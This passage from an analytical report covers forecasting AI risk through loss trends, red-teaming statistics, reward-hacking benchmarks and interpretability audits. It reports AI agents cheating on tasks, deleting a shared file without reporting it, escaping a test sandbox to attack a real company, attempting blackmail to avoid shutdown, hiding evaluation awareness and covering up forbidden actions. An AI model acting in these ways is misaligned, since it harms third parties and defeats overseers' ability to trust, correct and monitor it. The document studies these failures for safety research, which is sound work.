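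*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, reports that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen at about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. A forecaster relying on the old trend would have expected a fall of about 0.017 over nine months, whereas the new trend gives 0.117. According to 机器之心, METR found no comparable acceleration in a general index of capability, so a forecaster could not simply derive one trend from the other.

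The capability index has also had breaks in its trend. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, nostalgebraist points out that progress in OpenAI's models roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The trend was close to a straight line before and after each break. Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI coding agents that help with research. nostalgebraist asks whether it was instead a delayed version of OpenAI's, which followed the arrival of reasoning models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The scores so far fit both explanations, but a one-time gain from reinforcement learning would leave progress steady at the new speed, while AI systems that keep getting better at research could make it accelerate again.

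Reinforcement learning is also why loss alone can mislead. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on the company's behalf. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it does not measure what the model learns afterwards. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index.

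| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1 is far more capable. Among GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but only the third-highest capability score. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

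Kaplan adds that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for example by changing the last part of pretraining. Loss could therefore become a poorer guide to capability once a safety limit depended on it. A capability index is harder to fake because customers would notice a weaker product.

Computing power, another common basis for forecasts, has also become less informative. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability. He proposes tracking loss together with the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

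Outsiders also have to forecast from old data, because released models lag behind internal ones. In August 2026 Anthropic already had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, almost equal to the 0.237 of Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. Its best internal model in November scored 186.3 on the capability index, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2.

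## What red-teaming shows

Deployment simulation replays ordinary requests, so it tends to miss rare failures. Red-teamers look for these failures, and one successful attack proves that a failure is possible, no matter how many earlier attacks didn't work. If a developer has promised that a model will never reveal a customer's password, a single conversation in which it does so breaks that promise.

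Finding a flaw in a system makes it more predictable without changing how reliable it is. Once researchers had found the ring attack on KataGo, people could predict that the Go program would usually lose to it.

But the discovery does not show how often the failure happens in ordinary use, because the testers chose inputs to cause it. The ring attack, for example, had apparently never come up in ordinary play. A failure rate measured under attack is a reasonable forecast only for someone who expects the same attack.

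A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the testers may have missed a flaw. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain flaw. If the testers would find the flaw 80% of the time when it exists, finding nothing lowers that chance to 17%. If they would find it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 44%, so the developer has learned very little.

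### People and programs as testers

Companies hire specialists to attack their models, pay outsiders for each weakness they report, or hold public contests. In November 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan ran a 12-day contest. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. Participants got past the models' safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Attacks succeeded against all 24 models that Gray Swan ranked, at rates from 0.3% of attempts for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

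Only 1,179 of the participants, about 26%, succeeded in breaking a model. A developer who had hired one of them at random would probably have learned of no successful attack, and ten chosen at random would all have failed about 5% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, since some participants probably tried much harder than others. They still suggest that one tester's failure to break a model is weak evidence that it is safe.

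In automated red-teaming, a program, often another language model, searches for failures by writing requests, examining the answers and trying again. It can make far more attempts than a person. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a program that optimises its attacks can find failures too rare to come up in practice. It can also miss failures that matter, because it searches in the wrong place or settles on an attack that isn't the most effective.

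One way to judge how thorough a search is is to compare it with another. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set in February 2026, of building an internal method that finds as many ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters as the hundreds of people in its bounty programme do together. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September, and declared the goal complete in October. Such a comparison can reveal flaws that only one search found, but not flaws that both missed.

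### How small risks add up

An ordinary test records only whether a query caused a failure. Jones and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, get more information from each query by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show the behaviour in question. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request may draw 99 refusals and one harmful answer. A tester who sent that request once would probably record a pass, even though sending it thousands of times would reveal a failure rate of about 1%.

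Even a small chance of eliciting a harmful answer matters when a model answers many queries. For example, a hypothetical Model E has the same one in 20,000 chance of giving a harmful answer to any query. A hypothetical Model C gives a harmful answer half the time to one query in 10,000, and never to the rest. For each model, a test of 100 random queries, each sent once, would find no failure 99.5% of the time.

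Jones and colleagues use three measures of risk, and the two models differ on two of them. The table assumes that users send 10,000 queries.

| Measure | Model E | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate risk: the chance of at least one harmful answer | 39% | 39% |
| Worst-query risk: the highest elicitation probability among the queries | 0.005% | 50%, if a risky query comes up |
| Behaviour frequency: the share of queries with an elicitation probability above a threshold, here 10% | 0 | 0.01% |

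With 100,000 queries, the aggregate risk rises to 99.3% for both models. Model C's developer could remove the risk by finding and blocking the dangerous queries. Model E has no especially dangerous queries to block, and an attacker who kept asking would eventually get a harmful answer from it.

### Forecasting the riskiest query

A large deployment will probably include riskier queries than any in a small test. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability tends to rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds, the rule is

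−ln Q(n) = c × n⁻ᵏ

where c and k are constants that depend on the model, the behaviour and the kind of query. To find them, the researchers:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, of every query in the test.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p). On this scale, the rule becomes a straight line when they plot the scores against the logarithm of n.
3. Fit the line to the ten highest scores only. In a test of 1,000 queries, these cover roughly the top 1% to the top 0.1%.
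4. Extend the line to the number of queries they expect after release. For 100,000 queries, they read off the top 0.001%.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one test query in 100 has at least a one in a million (1 in 10^6) chance of drawing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one in 10,000 (1 in 10^4) chance. Multiplying the number of queries by ten cuts the exponent from six to four, or by a third. Under the rule, every further tenfold increase cuts the remaining exponent by another third.

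| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A developer who sent each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly have seen no failures. The 3/n rule would then put an upper bound of 0.3% on the average failure rate, but the developer could not learn from that bound that a few queries in a larger deployment would be far riskier than average.

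The rule's shape comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The theory allows several shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume one, the Gumbel distribution. The forecast also depends on only ten queries, so an unusual test set can distort it.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models from 2024 and their base models, using requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the risk from the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

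The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000. In the first case, the average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% of forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in percentage points.

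A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence. The new method leans toward caution, since an unbiased method would underestimate the risk half the time.

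The difference was larger for behaviour frequency. The new method's forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven, and the simpler method's by a factor of at least 2,000.

Most of these tests used a stand-in for harm: the chance that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, or a key word within it. The researchers could calculate this from the model's probabilities without generating any answers. But a model can word the same harmful instructions in many ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those containing a key word. The forecasts of worst-query risk in this test were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average.

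The method also worked on behaviour that no attacker had requested. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked it multiple-choice questions about topics such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest chance of a misaligned choice were wrong by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. When the test itself had revealed no failure, which is when a forecast is most useful, the errors were 14 points for the new method and 18 for the simpler one. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it would do in a real job.

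Red-teamers can use the forecasts to decide whether to spend their budget on a few queries from an expensive model or many more from a cheap one. The forecasts identified the better choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common winner. When the choice made more than a hundredfold difference to the result, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

All these results assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. The researchers drew both sets from the same pool and changed only the number of queries. Real attackers change their approach when one fails, and users bring a new model tasks that they never gave the old one. A test set of last year's requests might support a good forecast for ten million similar requests, but a poor one for the first week after someone publishes a new attack. The researchers also never forecast for more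 than a thousand times as many queries as they tested, whereas a popular model may handle billions a day. They suggest updating the forecast with real queries after release, which would make it less sensitive to changes in what people ask.

### Estimating rare answers with fewer samples

Repeated sampling takes a lot of computation when a harmful answer appears once in 10,000 attempts, which is why Jones and colleagues mostly relied on a fixed sentence. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events, to estimate the chance of any harmful answer to a query with less computation.

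The researchers alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers much more often. They then sample answers from the copy and give each harmful one a weight, equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Suppose the original gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the copy gives it once in five. Each appearance then has a weight of 1/2,000. In 500 samples from the copy, the answer appears about 100 times, so the weights add up to about 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives the correct estimate, about one in 10,000. Someone who took 500 samples from the original would have a 95% chance of never seeing that answer.

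With this method, Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also showed how much testers can miss by checking only one answer per query. They gave five openly available models 313 undisguised harmful requests and used another model to judge the answers. The table compares each model's single most likely answer with 10,000 random samples per request.

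| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Counts like these are sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, even a perfectly safe model would appear to give at least one harmful answer to 63% of requests. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's answers. Judging errors therefore probably don't explain most of Llama-3.1-8B's 74%, unless the judge is much less accurate on that model's answers.

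The researchers also had an AI model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. Some rewordings changed the risk by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer rose from less than one in a million to 19%. A red-teamer who gets a refusal to one wording therefore learns little about how the model would respond to others.

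Estimates for many queries together are more informative. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst-query risk in the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. This was an easier test than Jones and colleagues' because the second group was only about twice as large as the first. Angell and colleagues also split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups.

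The method requires access to a model's internal workings, which outside testers usually lack. The paper tests it only on single questions to models without a reasoning stage, although it describes how the method could extend to reasoning models and longer conversations. The method mainly improves on the earlier work in how it estimates the risk of each test query, and it leaves unsolved the problem of predicting what real users will ask.

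### Reading Gray Swan's cheating scores

Many red-team tests report a rate from scenarios that the testers chose. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking two questions about any safety test: what the testers measured, and what claims the measurement supports. The reward hacking scores that Gray Swan published in December 2026 are a good case for applying these questions.

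Gray Swan measured how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and that each agent tries every variant of a scenario five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

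A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Among the 20 models, scores ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%.

These scores are good evidence that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats far more than GPT-6.2 Astra in scenarios like Gray Swan's, since the gap is much too large to be chance. Smaller gaps are less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to the 1.1% scored by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol or the 8.0% scored by Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

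The scores do not measure how often the models cheat at work, because that also depends on how often a task offers a tempting shortcut. Suppose Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats on 62.8% of the tasks that offer one and never on other tasks. It would then cheat on about 0.6% of its tasks in an office where one task in 100 offers a shortcut, and on about 12.6% where one task in five does.

An average also hides where the cheating occurs, just as it hid the difference between agents X and Y. A model that scores 4% might cheat every time in one environment and never in the other 24. A company whose work resembled that environment would need the results for each one, which Gray Swan also publishes.

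The score also doesn't measure safety in general. Faisal notes that Google's newest Gemini models, which do worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's on cheating, were among the strongest at resisting hidden instructions in the material they read. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when a developer calls a new model safer than its predecessor, the developer means that the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

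A low score could also partly reflect evaluation awareness. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, where awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, so readers cannot tell whether its safety results look too good or too bad.

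Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the argument that the small-scale cheating in these scores is a warning about behaviour when more is at stake. Some evidence supports this. Faisal cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test also escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a real company, which shows that cheating on a test can harm outsiders. But the scores are averages over 25 scenarios, so they cannot show how a model's cheating changes as the stakes rise or how often it would cheat in serious cases.

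### Why cheating rates vary between tests

Other tests of cheating have produced very different figures. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all five cheating. This shows that each model can cheat, but the headline would also be true if each had cheated once in 1,000 runs.

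Reported cheating rates depend partly on what the testers count. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the successful runs. Earlier audits had found it in 0.3% of all the logs they examined, or in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis's models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so the same experiment gives a cheating rate of 37.1% of successful runs or 15.4% of all runs.

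When Kouremetis listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the overall rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although a stricter prompt increased cheating in four models.

Harder tasks can have a similar effect. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with built-in shortcuts. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, perhaps because their training discourages cheating only when they can find an honest solution. Simple changes that made the test environment harder to exploit cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents completed as many tasks as before.

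An agent's teammates can change its behaviour even more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Agents rarely cheated alone, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A red team that tested each agent separately could measure its rate of cheating accurately and still forecast the group's rate very poorly.

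Reports from real use avoid the problem of invented scenarios, but they rarely include the number of runs that went well. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents, of which 217, or 6%, involve reward hacking. The share of all runs that involve reward hacking could be far lower.

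## What interpretability shows

Testers can report only on the situations they have tried. Interpretability researchers hope to go further, because someone who knows how a model produces its behaviour might be able to predict what it will do in untested situations. In an early paper quoted in testingthewaters's *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), Elhage and colleagues suggested that reverse-engineering language models might help people find new safety problems, and perhaps even anticipate those of powerful models that nobody had built yet.

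A heating system shows what such a forecast requires. Suppose an engineer traces the wiring of a boiler and finds that a sensor switches it on whenever the room is below 18°C. The engineer can predict that it will heat an empty house in January, without waiting for January. But the prediction will be wrong if a timer that the engineer never noticed cuts the power at night. For a language model, getting from a mechanism to a forecast takes four steps:

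1. Find the parts of the model that seem to produce the behaviour.
2. Show that they cause it, by changing them and observing the result.
3. Show that nothing else in the model will override them in the new situation.
4. Derive a forecast that could turn out wrong, and check it.

A predictor that learns from past results can skip the first three steps, but it tends to do worse on tasks unlike those it learned from.

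### How a model adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024, adds two-digit numbers. Language models contain neurons, simple units that become more or less active as the model processes text. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained 30 million other units, called features, to approximate the neurons' activity. Many of these features respond to a single recognisable concept. For a given prompt, the researchers could then draw a graph showing which features influenced other features and the answer.

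When the model adds 36 and 59, it does two calculations at once. One estimates the total as roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits. A feature responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. The model combines the two results and answers 95.

The researchers also asked the model how it had done the sum. It described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same two routes as before, so the model's account of its own method was wrong.

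A graph of this kind describes the features, which only approximate the real model. To test whether the real model works the same way, the researchers changed the activity of individual features in it. The "6 plus 9" feature was also active in many places that don't look like sums. One was a citation of volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960, where the model had to write the year of publication. It wrote 1995, in effect adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model wrote 1998 instead. If the circuit is real, the last digit should change to 8, because 9 plus 9 is 18.

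### What the circuit predicts about errors

The addition circuit also suggests what the model's mistakes should look like. Suppose the model outputs the number closest to its estimate that has the right last digit. With an estimate of 92, it would output 95, the nearest number ending in 5. With an estimate of 89, it would output 85, which is wrong by exactly ten. A mistake on the route that computes the last digit would give an answer of about the right size with the wrong last digit, such as 94.

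The school method would produce a different pattern of errors. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85, but forgetting to carry can only make an answer too low, and only in sums that need a carry, whereas a bad estimate could make the answer to any sum ten too high or ten too low. A researcher could therefore test the circuit by checking which pattern the model's wrong answers fit.

Even if the forecast is right, it covers only the kind of error the model will make. The circuit doesn't show how often the estimate is off by enough to matter, so a company that wanted to use the model for its accounts would still have to count its mistakes on real sums.

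Lindsey and colleagues found another circuit that distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones and influences whether the model answers a question or says it doesn't know. When the circuit misfires, the model may hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues' theory explains why a model has to guess the birthdays of obscure people. The circuit suggests, more specifically, that the model is most likely to guess when it recognises someone's name but never learned the date.

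### How far current methods get

Researchers can find a plausible mechanism for some behaviours. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of what happens inside the model.

Current methods are strongest at the second step, showing that a mechanism causes a behaviour. This step is necessary because a feature can look relevant but have no effect. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that respond to the word "green" in similar kinds of text and are both active when a model has to name the colour of grass. Suppressing one changes the answer to "red", while suppressing the other changes nothing.

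To find out why, the researchers looked at which later features each one influences. The feature with no effect on the answer was mostly connected to features for the numerical colour codes that programmers use. The researchers reasoned that it should matter if someone asked for the code for green. When they suppressed it during that request, the model gave the code for blue. They had used the mechanism to predict the model's behaviour correctly, though only for one feature and one question.

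A broader test gave weaker results. The researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which only one feature changed the model's answer when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to change the answer. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing would score 0.5 on average. Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only the text that most strongly activated each feature. Its score improved to 0.355 when it had information about each feature's connections and the words the feature directly promotes. In a group of five, that is equivalent to ranking the right feature between second and third. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary, like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

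The third step, ruling out other influences, is the hardest. Lindsey and colleagues' method does not explain attention, the part of a model that moves information from one word to another. It also leaves some of the neurons' activity unexplained. In a circuit that finds opposites, such as "large" for "small", one crucial interaction seemed to run through attention, where the method could not detect it.

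In an experiment with poems, manipulating a known mechanism did not always determine the result. Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyming word before it starts a line, then writes the line to end with that word. Researchers took 25 random poems and activated the features for a different word, "rabbit" or "green", at the point where the model plans the rhyme. The line ended with the new word in 70% of cases. The planning features have a strong effect, since few of these lines would otherwise have ended with "rabbit" or "green". In the other 30% of cases, either something else in the model determined the ending or the intervention was faulty.

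A feature's meaning may change in unfamiliar conditions, where predicting a model's behavior from its internal mechanisms would be most useful. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) cites a neuron in BERT, an early language model, that seemed to represent one simple concept when researchers studied it in 2021. The pattern did not hold on a different set of texts.

Some researchers think the first step will soon become much easier. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most neurons directly, even in models with trillions of parameters, without first training a set of features. In an older image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. After ordinary design improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of them did. Cammarata calls the general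 claim a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers could describe far more of a model than they can today, but they would still have to work out how billions of individually understandable parts behave together in a new situation.

### Looking for a planted flaw

In all these studies, the researchers chose a behaviour and looked for its cause. A safety auditor has a harder job, because nobody knows beforehand whether the model has a problem or what it is.

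Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind test of model auditing in 2025. As Amodei describes it in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a red team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its tasks, and several blue teams then tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

The exercise shows that people can uncover a hidden problem and that these tools can help them. It is weaker evidence that the tools are necessary, since Amodei credits them in only some of the investigations. The blue teams also knew there was a flaw to find, whereas an auditor who has found nothing in an ordinary model after a week has to decide whether to keep looking.

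More recent audits use AI agents as investigators. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gave such agents a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. The tool has one copy of the model describe some internal activity and a second copy try to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. The researchers trained both copies to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, so the description has to contain useful information about the activity.

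In tests on deliberately misaligned models, agents with the tool did better than the alternatives and could succeed even without seeing the data used to train the flaw into the model. That matters to outside auditors, who often have no access to a developer's training data.

The descriptions can still mislead, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truth or readability. A phrase could help the second copy rebuild the activity while giving a human reader the wrong idea. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used independent methods to check the tool's pre-release findings about Claude Opus 4.6.

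Another method, Diff Mining, looks for words that reveal what a model learned in extra training. According to a summary by MATS, a research training programme, it found more than a third of the biases researchers had planted in a set of models, even though it wasn't searching for any particular one. It may have missed nearly two-thirds.

Researchers plant flaws so that they have a known answer to score an audit against. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, especially if the model makes no effort to hide it. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported that pre-release audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. A model that sabotaged the company only when it expected to get away with it would be a harder test.

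### Known and unknown signals

Researchers can detect a known internal signal much more easily than they can discover a new one. If they have examples of a model lying and telling the truth, they can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the two using the model's internal activity. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", a simple and boring technique that works.

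Researchers can also measure a probe's error rate by testing it on new examples and counting how many lies it misses and how many honest answers it wrongly flags. Accuracy depends on what the probe is meant to detect. Probes that try to predict early in a run whether an agent will fail have done little better than chance.

Researchers can also suppress a known signal and see what changes. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic suppressed signals of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in tests then rose from 0% to roughly 8%.

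An unknown signal has no labelled examples on which to train or test a probe, so nobody can calculate how many such signals a search has missed. Broad tools like Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' translator help because an auditor can read their descriptions without deciding in advance what to look for. In the audit of Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

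Goel and colleagues examined several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a test where the model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Haiku usually recognises the test and refuses. Only one of the features made it attempt blackmail when amplified. That feature's connections suggested that it was involved in acting out of desperation, while the others seemed to relate to discussing it. A developer with limited resources would do better to monitor the feature that led to blackmail attempts.

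Even an accurate probe can be hard to use if the behaviour it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive, the probe will catch 95 of the 100 deceptive conversations in a million. It will also flag 9,999 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms will be correct. The developer could use the alarms to choose which conversations to examine more closely, but could not safely act on an alarm alone.

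Interpretability tools can themselves be unreliable, and a tool's error can be mistaken for a fact about the model. In the October edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a tool that lists the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. The new version reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions. An investigator who used an older version and found no trace of a concept might have concluded that the model was not using it, when the lens had failed to detect it.

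### How far to rely on interpretability

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in April 2025 that interpretability research is urgent. A deceptive model's outward behaviour is poor evidence of its aims. Developers also have to find ways around a model's safeguards by trial and error. If they could see how the model works, they might be able to block all such workarounds at once and set limits on the mistakes it could make in medicine or finance.

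Amodei feared that this understanding would come too late. He expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years, but thought that AI as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore aimed to detect most problems in its models reliably by 2027. Its researchers had so far found about 30 million features in one medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case they had found at most about 3% of those in the medium-sized model.

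Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, argues against expecting interpretability methods to be highly reliable. He agrees that a sophisticated deceptive model could behave perfectly whenever people were watching, and that faking its internal activity seems much harder. But he thinks this argument holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability, whose tools have serious errors even when a model is not trying to fool them. It is also very hard to prove that a model is not deceptive, because an auditor who finds no sign of deception may have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 90% of a model, or even 99.99%, would be enough.

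Nanda loosely defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doubts that either interpretability or behavioural testing will achieve this for a superintelligent system without a major breakthrough. He is less sure about the long run, because large numbers of AI researchers might find methods that nobody can foresee.

Nanda's and Amodei's positions are closer than they first appear. Nanda originally wrote the post to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, then added a note that Amodei had not explicitly claimed this. Both want more interpretability research, but they disagree about whether interpretability can become dependable enough for people to rely on its results when the stakes are high.

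One reader of Nanda's post responded to his point about proving the absence of deception by suggesting that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, which might contain deception. Another replied that this option is a long way off, because existing explanations account for at most 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they address.

The second objection was that developers don't need to find every deceptive mechanism, only to know whether deception is common and increasing, or rare and decreasing, from one model to the next. This goal is more realistic, but it requires a tool that detects deception equally well in each new model. If the tool missed more deception in newer models, deception would appear to be falling when it wasn't.

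Nanda recommends combining several imperfect methods. Developers could read a model's written reasoning, set traps for it, and ask many copies the same question to look for inconsistencies. Interpretability would add another method, one likely to fail in different cases from the others. For the first very powerful systems, he considered monitoring written reasoning an easier gain than interpretability.

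Written reasoning has since become weaker evidence. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These changes strengthen the case for looking inside models, but they do not make the tools for doing so more accurate.

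Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems where it could measure progress. A year later, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks in full, and it now focuses on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

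Anthropic already uses interpretability to monitor models, with tools that translate their internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider these monitors reliable enough to be a primary defence. Researchers also use interpretability to investigate incidents, including some in which Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations explain what a model has already done, which is easier than predicting what it will do next.

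Lindsey's team also wants to predict how training will change a model's behaviour, which is closer to the original hope. This may not require fully explaining the mechanism, since Li and colleagues predicted where emergent misalignment would appear without tracing any circuits.

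## What the distinction means for deployment decisions

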